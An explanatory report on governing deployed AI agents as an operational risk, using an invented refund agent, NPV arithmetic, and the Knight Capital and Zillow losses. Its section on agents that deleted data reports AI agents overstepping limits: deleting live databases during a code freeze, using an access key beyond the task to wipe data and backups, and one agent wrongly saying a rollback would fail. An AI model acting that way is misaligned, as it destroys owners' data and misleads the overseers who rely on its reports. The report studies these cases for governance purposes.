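# Corporate Governance of Deployed AI Systems as a Continuing Operational Risk

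## What does it mean to treat a running AI system as a continuing risk?

Corporate governance divides authority and responsibility among a company's shareholders, board and managers. It determines who may commit the company's money, who answers for the result and who checks. Many companies now run AI systems that answer customers, move money and change computer code all day, and each has to decide how to govern them. A company can approve a system once, on a business case, much as it would a new machine or a software project, or it can manage the system as a possible source of loss for as long as the system runs.

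A hypothetical retailer uses an AI system to handle refunds. When a customer reports that a parcel arrived broken, the system looks up the order, checks the complaint against the refund policy, and then pays the refund, refuses it or passes the case to a member of staff. The system is an AI agent, which means an AI system that chooses and carries out actions through software tools, with little or no human approval of each step. It is also a deployed AI system, which means one in live use, whether the retailer built it or bought it from a supplier.

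| Refund agent (all figures invented) | |
| --- | --- |
| Cost to build | $2.0m, once |
| Cost to run | $1.0m a year |
| Cases handled | 1,000,000 a year, about 2,740 a day |
| Saving | $3 a case |
| Cases that go wrong in normal running | 0.2% |
| Average loss on a wrong case | $150 |
| Chance of a systemic fault | 5% a year |
| Effect of a systemic fault | every case wrong for about 24 days |
| Cost of a systemic fault | $10m |

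A wrong case might be a refund to a customer who had no right to one, or a refusal to a customer who did. In normal operation such cases are rare and scattered. A systemic fault is a single defect that makes a system go wrong in many or all cases at once. For example, the agent might start to misread the date on which the return period ends. The 24 days in the table are the time to stop, which runs from the start of a fault until the system no longer causes harm. It includes the time taken to detect the fault, decide what to do about it and halt the agent.

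Treating the agent as a capital investment means approving it once on its expected return and then reviewing it as a finished project. The retailer's finance staff forecast the savings and running costs, discount them to a present value, and compare the total with the $2.0m. If the result looks good, the project goes ahead, and some months after launch someone checks that the savings arrived. Treating the agent as an operational risk means managing it as a source of possible loss for as long as it runs. The retailer still needs a business case, but the lower half of the table matters as much as the upper half, and someone has to keep monitoring it because an error rate of 0.2% this month may be different after the Christmas rush.

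### Boards, risk functions and the three lines

Much of the vocabulary comes from banking. The Basel Committee, an international group of banking supervisors, writes standards and guidance for banks. In its *Corporate governance* (2026), the board supervises management, and senior management, which some companies call the executive committee, runs the business. The board can hand some of its functions to committees but keeps the responsibility. At the retailer, managers would propose, build and run the refund agent, and the board would have to satisfy itself that they had it under control.

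The Basel Committee's *Operational risk* (2026) gives the settled definition of operational risk as the risk of loss from inadequate or failed processes, people and systems, or from outside events. This includes legal risk but excludes strategic and reputational risk. If the refund agent pays the wrong people, or a customer sues over a refusal, the loss is operational. The definition excludes the loss if shoppers stop buying after reading about the incident in a newspaper, as well as the possibility that automating refunds was a poor idea to begin with. However, the Committee also tells banks that their operational risk managers should consider strategic and reputational risks where appropriate, and this will often be appropriate for a company whose agent talks to customers all day.

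Risk appetite is the amount and kind of loss that a board has decided in advance to accept in pursuit of its aims. The retailer's board might accept a low, steady rate of wrong refunds but refuse to accept any single event that could cost millions. The board could not tell from an error rate alone whether the agent stayed within that appetite.

Three groups then share the work, in an arrangement usually called the three lines. The first line is the business unit that runs the activity and owns its risk, which for refunds is customer service. The second line includes the risk function, which is separate from the business units, sets risk limits and checks that the units keep to them. It also includes compliance staff, who deal with legal risk. The third line is internal audit, which gives the board an independent view of whether the other two do their jobs. Suppose customer service reports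 that 0.2% of refund cases go wrong. The risk function should ask where the number came from and whether anybody checked a sample of refusals as well as payments. Internal audit should find out whether the risk function asked those questions.

The Basel Committee's guidance is for banks and does not bind a retailer, but the three lines are now used well beyond banking. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) published a refreshed version in July 2026, and its *Statements of Position* present it as adaptable to organisations with different structures and levels of maturity. Many firms have no internal audit department, and no general rule requires one. The Basel Committee lets small banks achieve independence more cheaply by separating duties and having someone outside the process review it, and a small retailer could do the same.

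### Five points of difference

A company that treats an AI agent as a capital investment makes its main decision before launch, when it can only forecast the agent's performance. If it treats the agent as an operational risk, launch is the first of many decisions. The Basel Committee asks banks to assess how the risks of a change evolve "from inception to termination", and warns that risk may rise as a new product or system grows from an introductory stage into something critical to the business. An agent that handled a few refunds in a pilot and now handles a million a year has grown in this way, even if nobody has changed its code.

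The two treatments also lead people to measure different things. A project review compares spending with the budget and savings with the forecast. Those numbers can look healthy during a systemic fault, because the agent still closes 2,740 cases a day at the usual saving even when every one is wrong. Operational-risk staff record losses, near misses and breaches of limits. They also agree in advance what level of each indicator should raise an alarm, so that nobody has to argue about what counts as bad during an incident.

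Responsibility tends to lapse when a project closes. The sponsor who argued for the refund agent and the manager who delivered it move on to other work. The IT department keeps the agent running, but nobody answers for the refunds it pays. Treating the agent as an operational risk requires a system owner, the named person inside the company who answers for what a deployed system does. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for Australia's industry department, calls for an identifiable party behind each agent who answers for its actions, the business process it carries out and the guardrails around it. At the retailer, the obvious candidate is the head of customer service, whose department's work the agent does. The retailer should not pick someone from IT merely because the agent is software.

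An investment case covers what it costs to build the agent and run it. Treating the agent as an operational risk also calls for a monitoring budget, which is the money, staff time and computing that the company reserves for checking the system after launch. The Basel Committee expects banks to give each of the three lines enough budget, tools and staff, and to invest in the necessary people and technology before they introduce a change. A retailer that waits until its first bad month to look for the money will incur more losses while it looks.

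A company usually writes off an investment over some years and replaces it when something better comes along. But it may have to stop a system that can cause losses the same day, so it needs a tested way of doing that and a fallback, meaning the people or simpler systems that take over the work when the agent is off. KPMG's *When AI moves from assistant to actor* (2026) lists questions for boards, including whether someone is accountable for supervising each system and whether management has tested the means of overriding it and shutting it down. KPMG sells advice on such matters, but the questions are good ones. Decommissioning means retiring a system for good, including its access rights, its data and the processes that depend on it. A retired refund agent remains a risk if its login to the payment system still works.

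Real companies mix the two treatments. An IT department unfamiliar with operational risk will quickly notice if the refund agent goes offline, but it is much less likely to notice if the agent is online and responding quickly but making mistakes.

### How an agent differs from other software and from an employee

Companies run a lot of software without any of this apparatus, so it is fair to ask why an agent needs it. APRA (2026), the Australian supervisor of banks, insurers and pension funds, found that firms tended to treat AI risk as "just another technology". Whether that is a mistake depends on how agents behave.

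Reid and colleagues define the agents they study as systems that work in a loop. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, plans a step towards a goal, the surrounding software carries it out, and the model takes in the outcome before planning the next step. They add that words such as "plan" describe a pattern in the output and do not imply human-like understanding. Conventional refund software instead applies rules that a programmer wrote, such as paying automatically if the order is less than 30 days old, and a tester can check the rules one by one. A tester cannot check the agent this way, because a small change in the wording of a request can change the result, and language models also produce fabricated answers and inaccurate statements of confidence. Reid and colleagues therefore separate capability, which is success under given conditions, from reliability, which is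 success on every repeated trial. A demonstration to the board before launch mostly shows capability.

The agent can also change without the retailer doing anything. Many companies rent the underlying model from a supplier, and when the supplier updates it, the same instructions and customer message may produce a different decision. The test results that supported the agent's approval came from the old version, which is no longer running. Suppliers of conventional software release updates too, so the difference is partly one of degree, but they can list the functions they have changed, whereas no supplier can list the refund cases that a new version of a model will decide differently.

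Speed and copying caused problems before AI agents existed. A payroll program with a bug will make the same error a thousand times in a morning. These problems matter more with agents because agents take over work that people used to do, and the controls around that work were built for people. A supervisor in a refunds department can check a clerk's work as it happens, and a doubtful case can wait until the afternoon. With an agent, as Reid and colleagues point out, a failure can spread faster than anyone can step in, and problems are referred upwards faster than people can deal with them. Companies respond by supervising the whole and stepping in on exceptions instead of approving each action, which KPMG describes as moving from a human "in the loop" to a human "on the loop". Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, doubts that human watchers can be enough. Agents that work at superhuman speed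 and scale are costly to monitor, and a company that had people check everything would lose the benefit of having the agent. Using other AI systems as monitors may help, though Kolt notes that they can fail in the same ways.

Running many copies of one agent raises a separate difficulty, because every copy shares the original's flaws. Reid and colleagues see no equivalent in a workforce of independently minded employees. A hundred clerks make different mistakes, and one of them may well ask whether the new policy really means what it seems to. The invented example includes a systemic fault because copies share flaws in this way.

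A model from a different supplier is probably worth having as a check on the first one's decisions, but the retailer should not assume that the two fail independently. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions whose outcomes had since become known. Their errors correlated at between 0.74 and 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Those figures are less reliable because some of the answers may have leaked into the models' training data, and forecasting events is not much like judging a claim about a broken parcel. Still, *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites two earlier studies which found that models from different providers choose identical wrong answers more often than chance would predict.

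The last difference is that an agent does not respond to the incentives that steer employees, such as pay, promotion, and the threat of dismissal or legal liability. Kolt quotes the legal scholars Lemley and Casey, who write that robots "don't necessarily care about money" and maximise whatever they are programmed to maximise. A developer could try to build in some self-interest, but an agent that looked after its own resources would have a conflict of interest with the company it worked for, which is the problem incentives exist to solve. Kolt also argues that incentives often address the wrong problem. They can motivate a disloyal executive to serve the shareholders, but a customer service agent that misstates company policy in an unfamiliar case lacks competence, which a bonus would not fix. Threats and rewards still work on the people involved, such as the system owner, the manager who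 wrote the refund policy and the supplier with a contract to lose, and this is a strong practical reason for making a named person responsible for each system.

Some of what companies know about managing staff also applies to AI agents. An employer cannot be sure how good a new recruit is before the work starts, and often cannot tell afterwards how well it was done. Kolt finds the same information gap between companies and their agents. Reid and colleagues list old remedies that still apply, including giving each role only the permissions it needs, keeping a record of actions, and preventing any single actor from both starting and approving a significant payment, as careful retailers already do with refund clerks.

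## What losses have automated systems caused after launch?

Well before AI agents existed, companies were losing money to automated systems they could not stop in time. Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 its order-routing software, a conventional program with no language model, sent out millions of orders that no customer had asked for, and the firm lost more than $460m. The record is unusually full because the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated. The details come from its settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied.

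### Knight Capital

The router split each customer order into smaller orders and sent them to the exchanges. An old function named Power Peg had once done this job, using a counter to stop sending smaller orders once they added up to the customer's order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and did not retest Power Peg. After that change, Power Peg would keep sending orders indefinitely if anything switched it on.

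In late July 2012 Knight installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers, so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme starting on 1 August. Knight meant the new code to replace Power Peg, and reused the flag (a yes-or-no marker on an order) that had formerly switched Power Peg on. A technician missed the eighth server, which still held the old code. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the installation, and nobody noticed the mistake.

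The first warning came at 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, when an internal system began emailing a group of staff about an error, "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these messages before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff did not usually read them. When trading began, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth, 212 customer orders set off millions of small ones, which led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

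Senior staff saw at the opening that something was wrong. A large position was building up in an account where Knight kept trades that it could not match to an order. The account had a limit of $2m, but Knight had not connected the limit to the router, so exceeding it did not stop trading. The monitoring screen did not display the limits or raise alarms, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also collected positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where a position came from. The router stayed connected to the market while the technology team searched for the cause. In one attempted repair, the team removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, and Power Peg then started on those as well.

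So Knight's staff spent much of the 45 minutes working out what was wrong and deciding what to do, after they had already seen the symptoms. The SEC found that the firm had no procedures to guide staff through such an incident, and that it needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. By the time Knight stopped the orders, it held about $3.5bn of shares it did not want and had sold short (sold without owning) about $3.15bn of others. The loss averaged roughly $10m a minute. A systemic fault in the invented refund agent costs the same amount over 24 days.

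Knight's compliance department led an assessment of the firm's controls in 2011. The assessors listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but did not consider what would happen if the router itself malfunctioned. That October, one trading desk mistakenly kept using test data after a weekend drill and lost nearly $7.5m. Knight changed that desk's system and added an item to a checklist, but did not ask whether its other systems could also send bad orders. In October 2013 Knight agreed to pay $12m in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their market access.

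### Zillow

The American property website Zillow lost more than Knight did, but over months instead of minutes. In 2018 it started a business called Zillow Offers, which bought homes for cash, renovated them and resold them. An algorithm estimated each home's value, and specialist analysts helped set the offer. In November 2021 Zillow announced that it would close the business and cut about a quarter of its staff.

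By early 2021 Zillow Offers was falling behind its rivals, and managers began a catch-up effort called Project Ketchup. Investors later sued, and a judge summarised their allegations in an order that Zillow Group (2026) filed with the US Supreme Court. The investors allege that purchasing managers raised the algorithm's offers by as much as 7%, and that purchases more than doubled in a single quarter. Zillow told investors at the time that the growth came from better pricing models and strong demand. Project Ketchup also cut the rates Zillow paid renovation contractors. Many of them then took on less of its work or none, and a backlog of unsold houses built up.

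In the third quarter of 2021, Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold only 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021). A company that buys so much faster than it sells learns what its purchases were worth long after making them. On 18 October Zillow confirmed that it would buy no more homes that year, and blamed a shortage of renovation capacity. On 31 October, before Zillow had disclosed that it was overpaying, analysts at the investment bank KeyBanc reported that it was listing many of its houses for less than it had paid. Zillow's managers may already have known this. Two days later, the company announced that it would close its home-buying business.

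Zillow Group (2021) wrote down the value of its homes by $304m and expected to lose another $240m to $265m in the following quarter, mainly on homes it had not yet bought. Losses continued after it stopped making new offers because it still had to complete purchases under contract. For 2021 as a whole, Zillow Group reported a pre-tax loss of $881m in the division that included its home-buying business. On 5 October 2026, the US Supreme Court declined to hear Zillow's attempt to escape an investor class action (Wolfe, 2026, *US Supreme Court won’t hear Zillow’s bid to escape investor class action*). Three weeks later, Zillow agreed to pay $212.5m to settle the case, though the settlement still needed court approval (Bishop, 2026, *Zillow agrees to pay $212.5M to settle investor lawsuit*).

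Whether Zillow's pricing model or its strategy was at fault is still in dispute. Chief executive Rich Barton blamed forecasting, saying home prices had proved far less predictable than the company anticipated. The investors blame managers, who they say bid above the model's figure to buy homes faster and did not say so. Zillow's finance chief lent the investors' account some support when he told analysts that "we needed to increase our acquisition pace", at a time when the pricing model was not keeping up (quoted in The Real Deal, 2021).

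A third explanation is adverse selection, which can cause losses even when the model is good and the managers are careful. Suppose an algorithm values one house $20,000 too high and another $20,000 too low. The owner of the first accepts the offer, and the owner of the second sells to somebody else. The algorithm is right on average, but the buyer has still overpaid by $20,000. Full Stack Economics' *How Zillow's homebuying scheme lost $881 million* applies the idea to homes with faults that a careful visitor would see and the algorithm would miss. The business-school case *Zillow Offers' "Volatile Error Rate"* (Lichtendahl and Boatright, 2022) treats it as one possible reason for the failure. A test before launch could easily miss the effect, because nobody in a test chooses whether to accept the algorithm's price. The invented refund agent would face a similar problem if people with false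 claims found out which stories get refunds approved.

These explanations are compatible. Zillow could probably have survived erratic forecasts if it had bought a few hundred homes a month, but it was aiming for 5,000. How much blame each explanation deserves matters for governance because the usual definition of operational risk excludes strategic risk. If managers knowingly overpaid in order to grow, much of the $881m loss came from a bad strategy, and a risk team that checked only for faults in the model would not have been looking for that. Because of a settlement, a trial is unlikely to decide the question.

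### Agents that deleted data

The agent incidents that made the news in 2025 and 2026 happened faster than either of these, and their costs are mostly unknown. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who founded a community for software companies, was trying out Replit's platform, on which an AI agent writes and runs software from instructions in ordinary language. Fortune (2025) reported, largely from Lemkin's own posts, that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and more than 1,190 companies. This happened during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the live system. Lemkin had also told the agent to show him all proposed changes first, according to SFist (2025). The agent could still write to the database despite the freeze and the instruction.

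The agent told Lemkin about the deletion and said that a rollback, which returns a database to an earlier state, would not work. He found that this was wrong and recovered the data by hand. News reports emphasized the agent's written apology, in which it said it had "panicked". A language model asked to explain a mistake produces a plausible explanation, so the apology is poor evidence of the cause.

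Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and offered Lemkin a refund. He also announced automatic separation of development and live databases, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent can only plan. The separation is the most revealing of these changes because it shows that an agent working on unfinished software had been able to reach live records. Neither side published a figure for the cost.

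A startup called PocketOS lost customer data in April 2026. Its founder, Jer Crane, wrote on X that an agent had destroyed three months of it in nine seconds. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus. Crane held both Cursor and Claude Opus responsible, but Baba Aissa (2026), in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* ("It's entirely this guy's fault"), found that online opinion mostly went against him. According to Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, the agent was doing a routine task when it came across an access key in the company's code. It used the key to reach the live database, then deleted the database and the backups, in that order. Smith's account is a blog post on a programmers' community site, which is weak evidence, but if it is right, Crane and his critics both have a case. The agent used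 a key that its task did not call for, and the company had left the key where the agent could find it and kept backups that the agent could delete.

In July 2026 the model Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it, according to Antipov (2026), *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* ("Database destroyed. I am to blame"). Backups restored only part of the data, and Antipov concludes that unrestricted access rights lead to expensive mistakes. Two other incidents are less certain, and the outlets hedged both reports. An agent with access to a production server reportedly wiped the finished edit of a television season weeks before its release (Tom's Hardware, *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*). Another allegedly deleted a developer's files at several hundred a second (TechRadar, *48,000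 files deleted in 103 seconds*).

All these agents were working on files or databases, and none was making payments to customers. A deleted database is obvious, but a refund paid to the wrong person looks like any other refund until somebody checks it. News reports are therefore a poor source for the kind of loss the hypothetical retailer is most likely to suffer.

### What the cases share

| Case | Change before the loss | What the system could reach | Duration | Cost on record |
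| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | New code, missing from one server | The stock market, with no automatic firm-wide limit | About 45 minutes | Over $460m |
| Zillow, 2021 | Higher offers and faster buying (alleged) | Company cash, through home purchases | Months | $881m division loss for the year |
| Replit, 2025 | None reported | A live database | Seconds, by the agent's account | No figure; data recovered |
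| PocketOS, 2026 | None reported | A live database and its backups | Nine seconds | No figure; three months of data |

Broad access is the most consistent feature of these cases. Each system had far more access than its task required, and no limit outside the system stopped it from doing damage. Knight had set a limit but had not connected it to anything that would enforce it, and Lemkin had given the agent an order it could disregard. For the retailer, a payment system that rejects any refund over $500 is a much stronger limit than an instruction telling the refund agent never to pay more than that.

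Changes made after approval explain the two older losses better than the newer ones. Knight changed its code and Zillow, if the investors are right, changed how it used the algorithm's prices, in both cases after people had reviewed an earlier arrangement. The reports on Replit and PocketOS do not describe any formal approval that a later change could have undermined, and Lemkin was experimenting. Suppliers could still change a product after a large company has approved it. Bill Lewis, a company chair, points out in Board Agenda that software firms now add agents to products their customers already license, often without asking for a fresh approval. Microsoft, for example, supplies some agents by default in Copilot. An approval given to an office software package two years ago may now cover an agent nobody at the company has assessed.

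Late detection and the lack of a rehearsed procedure for stopping the system did great harm at Knight. Someone who read the emails, or who had authority to disconnect the router at 9:35, would have saved most of the money. At Zillow, the equivalent safeguard was a rule for slowing purchases when resale prices fell short of the forecast. A rehearsed stop would not have helped PocketOS, because no person can detect a problem, decide what to do and halt the system within nine seconds. A company whose agent can delete data therefore has to rely on narrow permissions set beforehand and on backups that the agent cannot touch, and it has to practise restoring them. Lemkin got his data back because a working rollback existed, although he had to discover that himself.

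### How good the evidence is

These cases became public for reasons that have little to do with how typical they are. A regulator investigated Knight, Zillow had to report its losses because it is publicly traded, and Lemkin and Crane chose to post about theirs. A private company whose agent overpays customers for a month has no general duty to tell anyone, and may prefer not to. Small errors come to light mainly when a customer complains in public or takes legal action, as one did over a wrong answer from Air Canada's chatbot. The public record therefore overrepresents very large losses and dramatic small ones, and probably misses most of the moderate losses that a risk team would spend its time on.

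The records that do exist contain mistakes. *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor with an AI-generated summary, gives the outcome as "permanent data loss", although Lemkin had recovered the data. Mallett's *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (2026) says Anthropic operates Cursor, apparently confusing the maker of the model with the maker of the tool. Anyone who compiles statistics from such sources will repeat their errors.

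Counting cases does not produce a rate either. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* lists 188 cases in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells security software for AI systems, so it benefits if the number alarms people. The larger problem is that nobody knows how many agents were running or how many tasks they completed without trouble. Companies should be very worried if the 188 cases came from a thousand agents, but much less so if they came from ten million. Reid and colleagues note that researchers often do not agree even on how to measure how often a single agent fails. The 5% annual chance of a systemic fault in the invented refund agent is an assumption that no public data could confirm or correct.

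Surveys don't rely on news reports, but they have other problems. In October, *AI agents are testing corporate governance* (Gibson, 2026) reported the results of an IBM survey of more than 3,200 senior executives at organisations in eight countries across Europe and the Middle East. Eight in ten said that an AI-related incident had reached their board or top executives in the past year. In Gibson's summary, these incidents include "an agent failure, data exposure, AI-driven decision error, or AI security breach". That could cover an employee pasting a confidential file into a chatbot as well as a loss of millions, and the result doesn't show how serious the incidents were.

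The headline figure is also weak evidence about agents in particular. Only 35% of the executives said their organisations were running agents in production. Even if all of them reported an incident, another 45% of the whole sample reported one without having agents in production, and that is more than half of those who reported incidents. The answers also depend on what each executive heard about and chose to call an incident. A company with good monitoring reports more problems to its board, so it could look worse in the survey than one that misses its problems. IBM sells AI governance software, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, though that does not make the answers false.

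In the survey, only 40% of the organisations that had an incident reported changing their AI governance policy or framework in response. Some incidents were probably too minor to justify a change, and a company can repair a fault without rewriting its policy, as Knight did after its $7.5m loss in 2011. Looking ahead to agents that act without approval at each step, 29% of executives said they would need to be able to halt all agent activity across the enterprise at once. Only 37% had a formal, board-reviewed estimate of the financial risk from gaps in their AI governance.

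## What does the capital-investment treatment get right and wrong?

Companies use capital budgeting to decide which long-lived projects to pay for, including warehouses, delivery vans and software. A retailer that treated its refund agent as a capital investment would take the agent through the same steps.

### From business case to review

The people who want the project first write a business case setting out its expected costs, returns and lifespan. The hypothetical refund agent saves $3 on each of a million cases a year, or $3.0m. It costs $1.0m a year to run, which leaves $2.0m a year. The retailer expects to use it for four years.

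Four years at $2.0m is $8.0m, but the retailer should not simply subtract the $2.0m build cost and report a gain of $6.0m. Money that arrives in four years is worth less than money today, because the retailer could earn a return on today's money in the meantime. Net present value (NPV) allows for this by reducing each future amount according to how long the company has to wait for it:

NPV = −C + N₁/(1 + r) + N₂/(1 + r)² + … + N_T/(1 + r)^T

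Here C is the initial cost, N₁ is the net cash in the first year, T is the number of years, and r is the discount rate, the yearly return the company could expect from a project of similar risk. At 10%, $2.0m received in the first year is worth $1.82m today, and $2.0m received in the fourth is worth $1.37m. When the yearly amount stays the same, a shortcut is to multiply it by an annuity factor. For four years at 10% the factor is 3.17, so the agent's NPV is 3.17 × $2.0m − $2.0m, or +$4.34m. Any NPV above zero means the project should earn more than 10% a year.

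At the approval gate, an investment committee, or the board if the sum is large, then weighs the case against other uses of the money. After launch, accountants spread the build cost over the agent's expected life, which is called depreciation for a machine and amortisation for software. If the whole $2.0m qualifies, the charge is $0.5m a year for four years. NPV excludes this charge because the company spent the cash at the start.

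The last step is a post-implementation review, or post-audit, which compares the results with the forecast. Many large companies review their major projects this way, but *An exploratory study of the post-audit practices of large UK organisations* describes the review as the stage that many organisations ignore. *The politics of post‐implementation reviews* reports that political factors discouraged reviews of IT projects at the Australian offices of two global corporations. A sponsor whose forecast was wrong has little to gain from a review.

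Even a diligent review could miss the worst problem. The refund agent has a 5% chance of a systemic fault each year, so there is a 95% chance that a reviewer will find no such fault after the first year.

### What the first calculation leaves out

The +$4.34m counts the cost of building and running the agent, but not the cost of looking after it or of its mistakes.

| Refund agent over four years at 10% (all figures invented) | Amount a year | Effect on NPV |
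| --- | --- | --- |
| Business case as submitted | $2.0m | +$4.34m, after the build cost |
| Maintenance and basic monitoring | −$0.6m | −$1.90m |
| Routine errors | −$0.3m | −$0.95m |
| Expected cost of a systemic fault | −$0.5m | −$1.59m |
| Business case with all costs | $0.6m | −$0.10m |

Maintenance and basic monitoring covers the staff who keep the agent working as refund policies and the supplier's model change, and who check a sample of its decisions. Routine errors are 2,000 wrong cases a year at $150 each. The expected cost of a systemic fault is a 5% probability multiplied by a $10m loss, and the probability is much harder to estimate than anything else in the table.

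Leaving out maintenance and monitoring causes the largest error in the forecast. It is also the least excusable omission, because the retailer knows it will pay this cost every year. But the NPV turns negative only when the forecast includes all three missing costs. A finance team that added only maintenance and monitoring would still calculate an NPV of +$2.44m and would probably approve the agent.

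The NPV in the last row is negative, but modest changes to the inputs would make it positive. The agent breaks even at about $0.63m a year, so another four cents of saving per case would be enough. A fifth year of use would raise the NPV to +$0.27m, and cutting the yearly chance of a systemic fault from 5% to 4% would raise it to +$0.22m. A 10% chance would lower it to −$1.68m. All these inputs are invented, and a real retailer would know some of its own only roughly. The gap between the two versions of the case stays large under most reasonable changes to the inputs. Here it is over $4m, on a project that cost $2.0m to build.

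An appraisal should count only what changes when the agent takes over, and clerks make routine errors too. If clerks also got 0.2% of cases wrong at the same average cost, the retailer should not subtract the $0.3m for routine errors, and the NPV would be +$0.85m. To find out, the retailer has to measure its clerks' error rate before it replaces them.

Errors also cost more when someone has to repair the damage. In McKinsey's *Cost versus value*, David Tepper, whose company Pay-i sells software for measuring what AI agents cost and achieve, gives a rule for when to use an agent. The agent adds value if its probability of success exceeds the time a person needs to check the work divided by the time they would need to do it. For a two-hour task that takes six minutes to check, a success rate of just over 5% is enough.

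Tepper warns that the rule holds only when a failure changes nothing outside the agent, as with a bad document that someone throws away. An agent that tells a customer that a nonrefundable trip is refundable creates a new problem. Suppose sorting out such a failure takes four hours, on top of the two hours to redo the task. Using the agent then takes six minutes every time and another six hours whenever it fails, so it has to succeed more than 68% of the time to be worth using. The refund agent needs a far higher success rate, because each wrong case costs as much as the retailer saves on 50 cases. An error rate of 2% would eliminate the $3.0m saving.

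Another weakness of the table is that its $0.5m a year for systemic faults is an average, which the retailer will never actually pay. There is an 81% chance that no such fault happens in four years, in which case the NPV is +$1.49m. If one happens in the first year and none follows, the NPV is about −$7.6m. Tepper similarly says that the cost of using AI for a task is no longer a single number but a distribution. Averages are a sensible way to choose among many small projects, because good and bad luck tend to cancel out. But a board cannot use them to judge whether the company could bear a $10m loss, which is a matter of risk appetite.

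### Evidence on underestimated running costs

EY's *Unlocking agentic value* describes much the same omissions at real companies as in the invented business case. EY divides the cost of an agent into seven parts and says most companies put only three of them in a business case: usage fees, licences and computing infrastructure. The other four are governance, organisational change, expected failure and recovery, and possible future taxes on AI agents. EY does not say how many companies it looked at.

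Companies also misjudge the costs they do include. Suppliers bill much AI usage by the token, a small unit of text or other data that a model processes, and an agent can use many tokens on one task. In EY's example, a customer service exchange that cost $0.04 in 2023 cost $1.20 in 2026, because a system that used to look up an answer now plans, uses tools and calls on other agents. According to McKinsey's *The cost of intelligence*, token use can vary by up to 30 times when an agent repeats the same task. If the refund agent's running cost doubled from $1 to $2 a case, the NPV of the original business case would fall from $4.34m to $1.17m, before allowing for monitoring or errors.

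McKinsey also reports that 93% of respondents to its survey had exceeded their AI budgets. The survey had only 75 qualified respondents, according to MarketScale's *60% of agentic AI costs go to response refinement*. In a survey of 300 executives by WitnessAI, an AI security company, 68% said that at least some AI projects had gone over budget in the past year, and 33% said this happened mostly or always, CFO Dive reported. KPMG's *Global AI Pulse* (2026) surveyed 2,145 senior leaders. Almost half (49%) had delayed or scaled back agents when costs began to outweigh benefits, and only 35% could fully see what their AI systems cost to run. Another 13% learned the cost only when the bill arrived, according to PPC Land.

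The firms behind these surveys sell help with AI costs or risks. Also, an investment can exceed its budget and still be a good one. If the refund agent handled twice as many cases as planned, its usage bill would roughly double, but so would the savings. The surveys focus mainly on spending and include little about losses from errors. They are reasonable evidence that companies struggle to predict usage fees. The evidence that companies leave out monitoring and failures is thinner, and much of it is EY's own account.

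Practice seems to be changing quickly. In a September 2026 KPMG survey of US companies, 74% of leaders required a cost review when approving an AI project, up from 61% a quarter earlier. That review happens only once, but 70% of companies also had real-time dashboards for assessing performance, and 43% enforced limits on token or computing use. Few companies can now be approving AI projects and then ignoring them, at least on cost.

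### How US accounting rules treat the costs

Some people blame accounting for the neglect of running costs. In the United States, the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) sets the rules for software that a company builds or buys for its own use in ASC 350-40. The main choice is whether to capitalise a cost, recording it as an asset and charging it against profit over several years, or to expense it, charging it against profit immediately.

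KPMG's *Software and website costs* (2026) explains how the current rules divide a project into stages. A company expenses the costs of the preliminary stage, when it is still deciding what to do. It generally capitalises the direct costs of the development stage, such as coding and testing, including employees' pay for time spent on that work. It stops capitalising when the software is ready for its intended use, and normally spreads the asset's cost evenly over the software's useful life.

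Companies expense maintenance because it keeps existing software working and does not create a new asset. They also expense staff training on the software, whenever it takes place. Staff can take their skills to another employer, so accountants do not treat those skills as something the company owns. At the retailer, an engineer's pay for connecting the refund agent to the payment system would probably become part of an asset, but the same engineer's pay for checking the agent's decisions a year later would be an expense.

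In September 2025 FASB issued ASU 2025-06, which removes the project stages because most programmers now plan, code and test in short repeated cycles. As KPMG's *Accounting for internal-use software costs* (2025) explains, a company will start to capitalise costs once management has authorised the project and committed to funding it, and once it is probable that the company will complete the project and use the software as intended. A project does not pass this test while it depends on novel features that developers have not yet proved through coding and testing, or while its main requirements are still changing substantially. A project to build an ambitious agent could stay in that position for a long time, and the company would then expense more of the early work. The update does not change which kinds of cost qualify or when capitalising has to stop.

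The update takes effect for financial years that begin after 15 December 2027. A company whose year starts in January must apply it from 2028 but may adopt it sooner.

Whether a company capitalises or expenses AI usage fees depends mainly on what it used the AI for. Deloitte's *Accounting for AI Costs Associated With Internal-Use Software Development* explains that a company can capitalise even a flat subscription to an AI coding tool if it buys the tool for one qualifying project and uses it only to develop that software. It expenses a subscription that staff across the company use for many kinds of work. In one of Deloitte's examples, a company pays $1m in advance for a million AI credits that it expects to use in full. In one month it uses 200,000 credits on qualifying development, 100,000 on maintenance and 50,000 on general research. It capitalises $200,000, expenses $150,000 and keeps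 the other $650,000 as a prepayment. Without records that connect the credits to the work, the company may have to expense the full cost.

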